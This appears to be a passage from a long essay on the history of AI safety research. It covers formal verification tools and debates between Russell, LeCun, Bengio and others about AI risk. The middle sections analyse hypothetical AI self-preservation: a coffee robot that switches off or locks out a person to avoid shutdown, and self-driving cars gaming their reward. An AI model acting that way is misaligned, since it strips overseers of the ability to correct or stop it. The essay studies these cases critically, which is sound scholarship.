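Seshia's group turned several principles from the agenda into software. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that tests a whole system in a simulator. The user states a property the system should satisfy and describes a range of scenes in a language called Scenic, for example by specifying where cars may stand and which way they may face. VerifAI picks a scene, runs the simulation and scores how close the system came to violating the property. It can use these scores to choose scenes that are more likely to cause a failure.

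In one experiment, a simulated car had to change lanes to get around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. It was supposed to start when its neural network estimated that the cones were less than 15 metres away. Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to vary the positions of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. They found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed.

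Finding this fault did not require a mathematical definition of a traffic cone, which supports the idea of specifying the whole system. Engineers could also add the misread images to the training data. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how researchers used the toolkit to debug and redesign TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental system for steering aircraft on the ground.

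VerifAI searches for failures but cannot prove that there are none. In another experiment, a network that balanced a pole on a cart failed in 38 of 1,000 randomly chosen simulations. Even if it had passed all 1,000, this would have shown with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 330 attempts, assuming the simulator was realistic. Seshia and Sadigh had allowed for such methods in 2016, but their goal was systems with proven properties. Three years later, their own group was still mainly testing complete systems such as cars rather than proving properties of them.

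### Meetings between the two fields

Seshia and Sadigh wrote their agenda for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University on 27 and 28 June 2016. The White House co-sponsored the second day. On their page, CPS-VO's *Safety and Control for AI Systems*, the organisers asked how to create "productive collaborations" between AI researchers, people who apply AI, and specialists in assurance (showing that systems are safe). According to Carnegie Mellon's *Recorded Sessions*, Dario Amodei and the Future of Life Institute's Richard Mallah spoke on the first day. The second day had a session on mathematical models and reasoning, with speakers from Microsoft, Google and two universities.

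Contact continued at smaller events. In 2017, Seshia and three colleagues presented work on testing image networks for self-driving cars at ICML's Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop. The workshop series Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems held its sixth meeting in 2023, so it probably began in 2018. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, counts SafeAI and AISafety among the workshops that brought AI researchers and safety engineers together, and writes that such events found large audiences immediately. Terrier is a research director at CEA, a French public research agency that promoted these meetings, so he had a reason to describe them favourably.

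Verification remained a minor part of safety research at machine learning conferences, as the papers accepted at SafeML showed. An annual competition for neural network verifiers began in 2020, and a workshop series on the formal verification of machine learning followed in 2022.

### The two agendas compared

Both agendas treat specification and changing conditions as central problems. A flawed objective makes a robot behave badly in "Concrete Problems", much as a flawed property makes a correct proof useless in verified AI. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies "stay two metres from any object while moving", so it would pass verification, just as training would reward a cleaning robot that covers its camera. To handle changing conditions, Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to recognise inputs unlike their training data, while Seshia and Sadigh wanted them to monitor the assumptions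 behind a proof.

The agendas otherwise differed in most respects:

| | "Concrete Problems" | Verified AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | An office-cleaning robot | A self-driving or partly self-driving car |
| Evidence that a method works | Better results in experiments | A proof, or a systematic search that finds no failure |
| Usual places to publish | Machine learning conferences and preprints | Formal methods conferences |
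| Sources of support | Google and the Future of Life Institute, among others | US science and defence agencies and the chip industry |
| Advanced AI | Avoids superintelligence, but expects the research to help with distant risks | Does not discuss it |

The last two rows are probably connected. Formal methods researchers could extend an established line of work with money from their usual funders, and did not need an opinion about superintelligence. Many of the AI researchers they met did not want to discuss it. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalls that speakers at that summer's White House meetings on AI often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

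The two groups rarely cited each other, and mostly in passing. In 2016, Seshia and Sadigh cited "Concrete Problems" once in their introduction, in a sentence about risks from AI. "Concrete Problems" came out first, so it could not cite their agenda, but it did mention formal work on aircraft and traffic control. It also recommended reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach, and cited work on it that included a paper by Sastry and two co-authors. The 2017 revision of the verified AI agenda went a little further, with a passage on "safe exploration", one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems". Katz and colleagues cited no safety agenda. They presented verification as a response to adversarial examples and the needs of aircraft certification.

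Formal methods researchers had closer personal ties to safety researchers than the citations suggest. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", also worked with Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia in 2016 on cars that predict how human drivers will react to them and plan accordingly. But Reluplex, the best-known verification result of the period, would probably have been developed without "Concrete Problems". Verification papers are therefore good evidence that researchers cared about reliable AI, but weak evidence that they were responding to that agenda.

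### Specifying what people want

Formal verification proves that a system has a precisely specified property, and nobody can write such a specification for "do what we want". This is a serious objection to verification as an answer to Russell's argument, which rests on the difficulty of specifying human values.

In reply, Seshia and Sadigh proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole system. This works for the car because its most important requirement concerns a distance that sensors can measure. It works less well for an assistant meant to give good advice, because no measurement of the whole system's behaviour captures what people care about.

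Terrier suggests matching the method to the specification that is available. Some learned systems, such as ACAS Xu, have formal requirements. For others, a simulator can serve as the specification. If there is neither, engineers can still prove robustness to defined disturbances, such as changes in lighting. This makes verification useful for more systems, but it proves less about those with the least clear requirements.

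Terrier also points out that critics have underestimated formal methods before. In 1979, three computer scientists wrote that "program verification is bound to fail", yet certification processes in aviation, rail and nuclear power now recommend formal methods. This precedent is better evidence about how large a system can be verified than about whether its requirements can be specified. Railway engineers could already say what a signal must never do and had only to prove that it wouldn't, whereas people disagree about the requirements themselves when these involve human values.

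A more limited reply is that a proof can be valuable without covering everything people want. An engineer who proves that a car's brakes always respond to the pedal has removed one way for the car to cause harm, even if it has other faults. Similar proofs might guarantee particular limits on a more capable system, if someone can state those limits precisely and a verifier can handle the system.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

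Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. The annual competition still includes the 45 aircraft networks and ten properties that Katz and colleagues used. Some of those proofs originally took days, but in 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per problem. The competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026. The 2026 winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Researchers are still extending Reluplex itself, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

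The 94% measures progress on problems that researchers chose because verifiers had some chance of solving them. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it came with only 18 problems, some of which allow changes to a single pixel. The set for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, uses two image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have many billions.

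Certified robustness also remains hard to achieve. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for image classifiers trained with recent methods. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the label.

| Images | Permitted change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Best certified accuracy |
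|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Changing each pixel's value by up to 8 out of 255 is barely visible, yet the classifier certified against such changes misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. A car could not rely on a network this inaccurate to detect pedestrians.

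Language models are also difficult to verify because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten items. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. Looking inside the network can avoid this, as in the braking example, where the proof covered infinitely many distances, but current methods cannot do so for models of that size. The paper recommends restricting proofs to sets of inputs with a regular structure.

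Another approach is to verify a small filter placed in front of a large model. One set of competition problems involves networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units, which recognise requests for medical advice or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier must prove that the network gives the right answer throughout a region of those numbers that contains many rewordings of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any rewording that falls outside the region.

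Verifiers can also be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. One gave 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug, while the winner gave one. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. This would also help with tools that no person has written line by line, such as the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

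## Public scepticism and its reasons

Formal methods researchers could work on verified AI without taking a position on superintelligence, but journalists often asked prominent AI researchers for their views on it, and many of the answers were dismissive. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Oren Etzioni, Michael Littman of Brown University, Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu. For Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), a journalist questioned LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and the two founders of a start-up. The quotations in these articles come from seven people prominent enough to interview. They show which arguments sceptics used, but not how many other researchers agreed.

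Researchers who dismissed the danger could still support safety research. LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), all signed the 2015 open letter, as the blog post *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015) pointed out.

### Intelligence and the drive for power

The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Etzioni's complaint that the popular AI dystopia "equates intelligence with autonomy". He wrote that an AI pursuing its own purposes would be like a calculator that started making its own calculations. Littman similarly dismissed predictions of "computers suddenly waking up", and Ng said that most people he talked to saw no path to sentience. These objections answer science fiction films better than they answer Russell's argument, which sets consciousness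 aside at the start and requires only a machine that is very good at pursuing the objective people gave it.

In a public lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) further developed the distinction between intelligence and autonomy. He gave drunk teenagers as an example of a lot of autonomy with little intelligence. AlphaGo, which had beaten a champion Go player the year before, was intelligent but had so little autonomy that it could not decide to play a different game. Computer viruses aren't intelligent, but they do damage by spreading on their own. A weapon that decides for itself whom to kill is frightening because of its autonomy, and more intelligence might help it to spare civilians. On this view, people can stay safe by limiting what a system may do without them, however intelligent it becomes.

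In the same lecture, Etzioni described a misspecified objective. He imagined telling a digital assistant to reduce his hard drive usage, and the assistant deleting a dataset that took years to assemble, along with a funding proposal and all its copies. He concluded that machines lack the common sense to recognise harm, and he wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch. Safety researchers also wanted an off switch, but Russell argued that a capable system would have a reason to stop people from using it.

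LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave a stronger version of the objection in September 2019, in *Scientific American*'s "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that intelligence is a means of achieving goals and does not supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems have not gone through. The urge to dominate varies even among intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. They argued that people tend to link intelligence with domination because the two happened to evolve together in humans.

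Russell accepted much of this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, published in October 2019. He agreed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. But he denied that leaving out a survival instinct would help, because a machine that is switched off can't achieve its objective, whatever it is. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected that a program clever enough to subvert society would surely understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replied that it might well understand this and carry on, since its objective gave those problems no weight.

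Etzioni's distinction is sound for a program that only recommends moves in a board game. It is less reassuring about machines that people want to act for them, such as the self-driving cars he was looking forward to. The disagreement outlasted the decade. In his 2025 survey, Field found that experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

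### The coffee argument

On Facebook, LeCun posted the article he had written with Zador, and it started a long argument with Russell, Bengio and others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. A commenter, Elliot Olds, began by pointing out that LeCun had never directly addressed the main worry, that survival and power are useful for almost any goal. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown because that would end its trading.

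Russell then described a simple decision problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the person. Russell said the best solution always includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred, emotions or a survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. The robot gets 0.99 on average if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button first. Pressing the button is better whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero, as long as pressing it carries no penalty.

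Zador disputed that last condition, arguing that killing people is risky because others may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the example, if pressing the button carried a 2% risk of retaliation that stopped the robot, pressing it would earn the robot only 0.98, less than leaving the person alone. Zador compared Russell's solution to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct but unnatural choice. He added that an all-powerful robot would have harmless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell called the idea of protector robots "frankly terrifying" and replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off was another outcome he wanted to prevent.

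Russell's example refutes the claim that self-preservation has to come from evolution or from a designer who builds it in, but it doesn't show how often real tasks resemble the example. In a later review of the exchange, the blogger turntrout complained that nobody had recognised that the real question was how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, or one that a system will learn.

### LeCun's answer

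Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, and LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Nobody competent would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without terms that act as safeguards.
3. Nobody competent would leave out a way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appears.
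4. Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as people are vulnerable to viruses far less intelligent than they are.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

He said he understood the coffee argument but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared it to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when no one would build such a car.

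The coffee example shows both the use and the limits of a safeguard term. Suppose the designers subtract 10 from the reward if the robot harms the person, but the robot can also lock the person out of the room.

| Robot's plan | Reward for coffee alone | Reward with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switch off the person, then fetch it | 1 | −9 |
| Lock the person out, then fetch it | 1 | 1 |

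The safeguard rules out one plan, and the robot adopts another that the designers didn't foresee. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute made the general point that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. He also wrote that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to give a coffee robot the ability to kill but no priorities to constrain it. She said that aligning machines with human values was "still a research challenge", but was more optimistic than Russell that researchers would solve it.

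LeCun's better defence was that designers could keep adding terms to the objective, so if the robot locked somebody out, engineers could forbid that too. He pointed out that people have corrected misaligned values for thousands of years, by educating children and by passing laws for adults, companies and governments. He thought machines should be easier to correct, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws only give people reasons to behave. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the people in charge could teach a system to behave properly without reprogramming it. Christiano and colleagues had taken a step towards this two years earlier, when they published a method that learned a reward from people's comparisons. LeCun treated correcting a machine's objective as ordinary engineering, but safety researchers had listed it in their agendas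 as an unsolved problem.

### Where the disagreement came to rest

Russell and LeCun both used Facebook as evidence. Russell had said that designers install wrong objectives all the time, citing social media software that maximises clicks as one example. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his case, because capable engineers had still given the wrong objective to a platform that was not especially intelligent but reached billions of people. LeCun called the story unremarkable, since people had noticed bad side effects and taken measures against them.

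The case supports Russell's claim that competent people make such mistakes and LeCun's claim that they can correct them. It does not show what would happen with a system that had both a reason and the ability to resist correction, because Facebook's software did not resist changes to its objective.

Russell also objected to LeCun's statement that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such". He replied that nobody designed corporations to threaten humanity, but fossil fuel companies had pursued profit and delayed action on climate change for decades. LeCun said such problems belonged to law, economics and policy and were not specific to AI. He added that almost no AI system at the time was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance, which then performed their tasks without reference to any objective.

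Summarising the dispute, Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing misaligned values, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. When he raised the possibility that systems could foil attempts to set their objectives, LeCun answered that equally powerful AI could set the objectives. LeCun compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network judges the output of another. Bengio, whose group had helped invent these networks, warned that such judges tend to be biased and that training a system against a fixed judge doesn't work.

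LeCun then said he thought everyone could accept that no one can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, must do so whenever bad effects emerge, and should have an easy way to train small changes. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system that had a bad objective people somehow could not modify and enough power to threaten humanity's existence.

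The reproduced text ends with a comment by Bengio. He wrote that when agents were weak, mistakes in their objectives did limited and local damage. More powerful agents can more easily exploit a flawed objective and do more harm, which leaves less time to react. LeCun's method of correcting objectives along the way therefore depends on early failures being visible and small enough to survive, and neither side had evidence about whether they would be.

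### Hype and fear

Some researchers disliked the talk of danger because of its effect on the public. In Knight's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), Bengio said that people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI. He partly blamed journalists who wanted a story about a lone genius in a garage and companies that wanted to advertise a revolution. According to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, LeCun also complained in 2017 that every press article on AI used to come with a picture of the Terminator, though he had begun to see fewer of them.

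The open letter also received this kind of coverage. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist accused other reporters of lying when they presented the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the magazine that one purpose of the letter was to calm the hysteria.

The objection is strongest when fear would delay something useful. Etzioni told his 2017 audience that more than 30,000 people die on American roads each year and that AI could prevent many of these deaths. He quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as saying that people were already dying for lack of AI, because hospitals had no systems to catch doctors' mistakes. Etzioni also thought the United States would put itself at risk by slowing its research while China was trying to take the lead.

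Russell replied that nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. He also argued that accidents destroy benefits, noting that in the two decades after 1990 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before the Chernobyl disaster. Etzioni could also use that comparison, since someone who considers nuclear power safe would blame public fear for much of the lost capacity.

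The objection that frightening talk does harm does not refute Russell's argument, because the danger may still be real. The objection applies only to how people describe the danger, and some safety researchers, including Amodei and colleagues, had avoided extreme scenarios.

### Present harms

Other critics thought that the wrong dangers were getting attention. Crawford and Calo argued in a 2016 Nature commentary, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already in use in courts, hospitals and police departments. They cited a 2013 study in which Google searches for names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal record checks. They also cited a ProPublica investigation, which found that software judges used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as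 often as white ones.

One of Crawford and Calo's cases closely resembles the faults that the safety agendas described, because the data left out something that doctors cared about. A program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who needed further care. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine the hospital's rules and the insurance policies behind the records, as well as the algorithm. They called this a social-systems analysis, and thought it should also cover whether to build a given system at all.

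They saw thought experiments about superintelligence as valuable but insufficient, and said these had dominated public debate. They had little interest in the technical work on control. Their article mentions Google's proposed "red button" and cites Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents, but only as an example of companies taking basic steps to avoid outside scrutiny.

Zador and LeCun also called the Terminator scenario a distraction, but from different harms, mainly AI weapons and lost jobs. Some of the academics interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, considered stories about superintelligence important but also thought they might draw attention from more pressing issues.

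The claim that warnings of existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms covers both public concern and research effort, and the evidence for each is different. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and the catastrophic headlines did not distract them from those harms.

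A researcher who spends a year on reward hacking cannot spend it on biased court software, but very few people made that choice between 2015 and 2019. Talk of a robot apocalypse, if it was a distraction, distracted newspapers more than researchers. Even in 2019, papers on safety, narrowly defined, were a tiny share of those at the leading conferences, and researchers surveyed that year rated fairness in criminal justice as more important than value alignment. Crawford and Calo had also helped to organise the 2016 White House workshops, where, by one participant's account, speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

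### Researchers who took a middle position

In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz doubted that a machine could keep designing better versions of itself in an "intelligence explosion", but they still asked for research on losing control of AI. They wrote that such a process conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They allowed that self-design might still produce large jumps in ability. They also pointed out that a system would not have to be particularly intelligent to be dangerous if it controlled financial markets or large weapons without careful supervision.

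Dietterich and Horvitz asked colleagues to concentrate on five nearer-term risks: bugs, cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", confusion when control passes between people and machines, and economic disruption. The Sorcerer's Apprentice is their name for a misspecified objective. For example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour. They observed that many stories about superintelligence running out of control are versions of this problem. They wanted systems that work out what people intend, ask for directions when they need them, and always accept feedback.

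Their view overlaps with Russell's on the fault and the remedy, but they thought the problem less urgent because they judged the risk of losing control to be possibly "very small and far in the future". They still thought computer scientists should keep investigating it. A researcher who fully agreed with their article could consistently have signed the open letter, worked on "Concrete Problems" and told a reporter that talk of killer robots was silly.

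Bengio's view shifted during the period. Asked about self-improving AI in January 2016, he said that researchers did not build AI that way and that machine learning was slow and painstaking. When Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the consequences, he said "Absolutely", but he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment. By 2019 he found it hard to deny completely that future systems might foil attempts to give them safe objectives, and he called for more research on value alignment. He praised Russell's idea that a machine should be uncertain about its objective and avoid actions that might do harm. He still worried that a single greedy or foolish person could release a dangerous system.

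### What ordinary researchers thought people misunderstood

The 2016 survey of conference authors helps show whether other researchers shared the views of the prominent ones. It included a question, given to only some respondents, about how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 118 who answered, 74 also described the most important misunderstandings. One person at AI Impacts sorted these descriptions into categories and another checked the result. Some descriptions went into several categories, making 102 entries in total. The table combines the categories into broader groups.

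| What people get wrong, according to respondents | Entries |
|---|---|
| They overestimate current AI or underestimate the distance to general AI | 32 |
| They think AI will be human-like or go outside its programming, or they confuse intelligence with something else | 15 |
| Fiction or poor reporting has misled them | 12 |
| They expect humans to become obsolete, or expect sudden events | 12 |
| They expect AI to control people or come into conflict with them | 11 |
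| They underestimate systemic social risks | 2 |
| They overestimate the distance to strong AI | 2 |
| Other | 16 |

The largest group combines three of the original categories, which Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, thought expressed a single view. As she paraphrased it, the impressive examples people see are a large share of what AI can do, and it often fails on small variations of them. The view also held that building a machine that could live successfully as a rat would already be wildly ambitious. This led her to conclude that general AI was probably further away than she had thought.

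Etzioni's objection also had support, with 15 entries on machines that behave like people or break free of their programming. Another 12 supported the complaint about hype. But only two concerned neglected social risks, and no category covers LeCun's main claim in his reply to Russell, that engineers can correct objectives as they go along. This is probably partly because the question asked about misunderstandings. People would tend to answer it by listing factual errors, and someone who accepted Russell's facts but expected engineers to cope would have had little to write.

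Grace also pointed out that the question covered everything from Russell's argument to reporters' worries about killer sex robots. Most respondents thought people's concerns rested largely on misunderstandings, but many may have had the reporters' worries in mind. She also suspected that researchers who would not worry about something decades away might assume that anyone who does worry expects it soon, and then try to correct a forecast the worried person never made.

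### Rejection, dislike and indifference

People who made sceptical remarks in this period may have considered Russell's argument and rejected it, disliked its advocates, or never encountered it. LeCun clearly belonged to the first group in 2019, since he restated the argument correctly before answering it. Among conference authors who read the argument in 2016, a minority of 30% rejected it outright, as they thought it pointed to no real or important problem.

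Dislike is easy to find in the public record. LeCun said in an interview that most of the people who had asked him about superintelligence removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers or even computer scientists. That was true of Musk and Hawking, but not of Russell, an AI researcher. Etzioni compared people who feared AI to weavers throwing shoes into mechanical looms. The other side was no more tactful. Russell told Vanity Fair that people had explained self-preservation to LeCun "in very simple terms", and LeCun was still complaining about it in the Facebook exchange.

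Russell attributed much of the scepticism to tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against what looked like an attack. His main evidence was the claim, made without argument in a 2016 report from a long-running Stanford study of AI, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He found it strange for AI researchers to defend their field by predicting that it would fail. Tribalism may explain some careless remarks, but it is a poor explanation for LeCun's five answers or Dietterich and Horvitz's doubts about self-improvement, which people can assess without knowing anyone's motives.

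In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) wrote that AI practitioners were either "oblivious" to the alignment problem or did not seem to care. One reason they gave was that the problem seemed to require a form of machine intelligence whose arrival nobody could predict. The other was that the literature defined misalignment so broadly that every technology counted as unsafe. They were writing from inside the industry, as Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua led Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology.

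To fix the definition, they distinguished two ways a system can lead to disaster. In strategic misalignment, the system changes the world while it is learning to maximise its reward. In agnostic misalignment, the system only learns from data, and the harm comes later as a side effect of its use. They classed Netflix's recommendations as agnostic because the software learned what viewers liked and binge viewing followed after its release. They noted that cows also do unintended harm by producing methane, and nobody calls that an AI problem. They proved that, under their definitions, learning from a fixed body of data is never strategic, so most machine learning in use at the time was safe in this sense. The distinction is less clear for a recommender whose owners keep retraining it on data from viewers it has already influenced.

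Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought practitioners still had reason for concern, because a company could create strategic misalignment with existing technology by releasing a reasonably good product and letting it continue to learn from its users. Their example was a fleet of self-driving cars whose reward consisted only of penalties for accidents, driving below the legal speed and jerky motion, so the best possible score was zero. Nothing in the reward required the cars to carry passengers. One day all the cars stop and the passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive empty along the highway at exactly the legal speed, with no accidents and almost no jerky motion.

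Their account of practitioners' attitudes was not based on a survey, and the two reasons they gave may mostly reflect the people they worked with. Still, it fits Field's later finding that most of the experts he surveyed had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, even after years of publicity. Researchers who had never come across an argument can't be counted as rejecting it, but until they spoke up, nobody could distinguish them from those who had thought about it and disagreed.

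## The objection that safety research was premature

Many people who accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous still thought that nobody could do useful safety research on it until it was closer or better understood. This view, often called the prematurity objection, may explain why most researchers in the 2016 survey rated work on Russell's problem as less valuable at the time than other work in AI, although the survey included no question about their reasons.

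People who wanted to wait gave four different reasons, often several at once:

- Advanced AI is too far off to matter yet.
- Nobody knows how it will work, so nobody can test a solution.
- Later researchers will have better tools and more knowledge.
- Early work takes effort away from more urgent problems.

Answering one of these arguments may not answer the others. Someone who expects advanced AI in 15 years might still think that nearly all the useful safety research will happen in the last five.

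### Ng's remark about Mars

The best-known statement of the objection is Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reported a short version from a San Francisco conference: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

Ng had made the comparison about a year earlier in an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Siegel (2015) linked to the interview under that title on 27 February 2015. Ng said that he did not work on evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that people might colonise Mars within hundreds of years, and that overcrowding and pollution might then kill them. He granted that this would be a pressing problem, but said that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought AI might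 turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

Ng's original remark was more modest than the short form. He was explaining his own choice of work, whereas the short form makes the worry itself sound absurd. He also combined two separate reasons, that the problem was distant and that people couldn't work on it. People can sometimes work on distant problems, as engineers do when they design a flood barrier for a storm they expect once in a century.

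In 2016 Ng told the conference that he had no objection to other people forming committees on the subject, but "I don't want to be on it". He was harsher on Quora, where he answered the question *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* by writing that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". Each time, he named job losses as the more serious problem. In January 2019 he again said, in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

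The comparison between dangerous AI and overcrowding on Mars has a weakness apart from the dates. A population on Mars would grow slowly and could be counted, so the colonists would see overcrowding coming. One of the main points in dispute was whether people would get similar warning of dangerous AI.

### Other arguments for waiting

Yann LeCun made a similar argument, telling an interviewer that some things were worth worrying about today, while others were so far off that they were material for science fiction.

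Ng argued that the design of advanced AI was still unknown. Translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English text than any person could read in a lifetime, but they translated much worse than people. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog expressed the same worry through an analogy to computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have recommended keeping the punch cards in a locked box. Safety research in 2015 could look just as misguided to later generations.

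The economist Robin Hanson made the fullest case for waiting in an interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He agreed that AI would eventually deserve a good deal of effort, but he thought that people who anticipate problems successfully usually have concrete designs to work from. Later researchers will know more, and they can also have more to spend because savings grow. At a return of 5% a year, a donor who keeps $1 million for ten years has about $1.6 million.

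Hanson also thought that far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future were already focused on AI. He feared that the public would come to see early warnings as false alarms and take such concerns less seriously when the problem became acute.

Some advocates wanted to start early to build a research field, even if its first results were of little use. Hanson responded by imagining people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought a field was worth building only if the time needed to build it roughly matched the time until people needed it, and that a tenfold mismatch would be crazy. Early work looks more reasonable by that test under the 2016 survey's forecast, which gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 45 years. If a field takes 15 years to build, the mismatch is threefold. But Hanson distrusted such forecasts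 and expected human-level AI to take at least a century.

### Replies to the four reasons

In his lecture slides, Russell answered the argument that advanced AI was too far off to worry about by imagining an email from an alien civilisation. The aliens warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. He argued that control would be easier the sooner people started, because commercial and military momentum would only increase. Researchers would also need time to agree on concepts and standards, and governments would need even longer to set up worldwide regulation, if it proved necessary.

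The email makes the date seem more certain than it was, since nobody had announced when advanced AI would arrive. Russell's argument still holds as long as the chance of its arrival is too large to ignore. His reasons for starting early also apply better to standards and laws than to algorithms, because a later team might work out the algorithms quickly.

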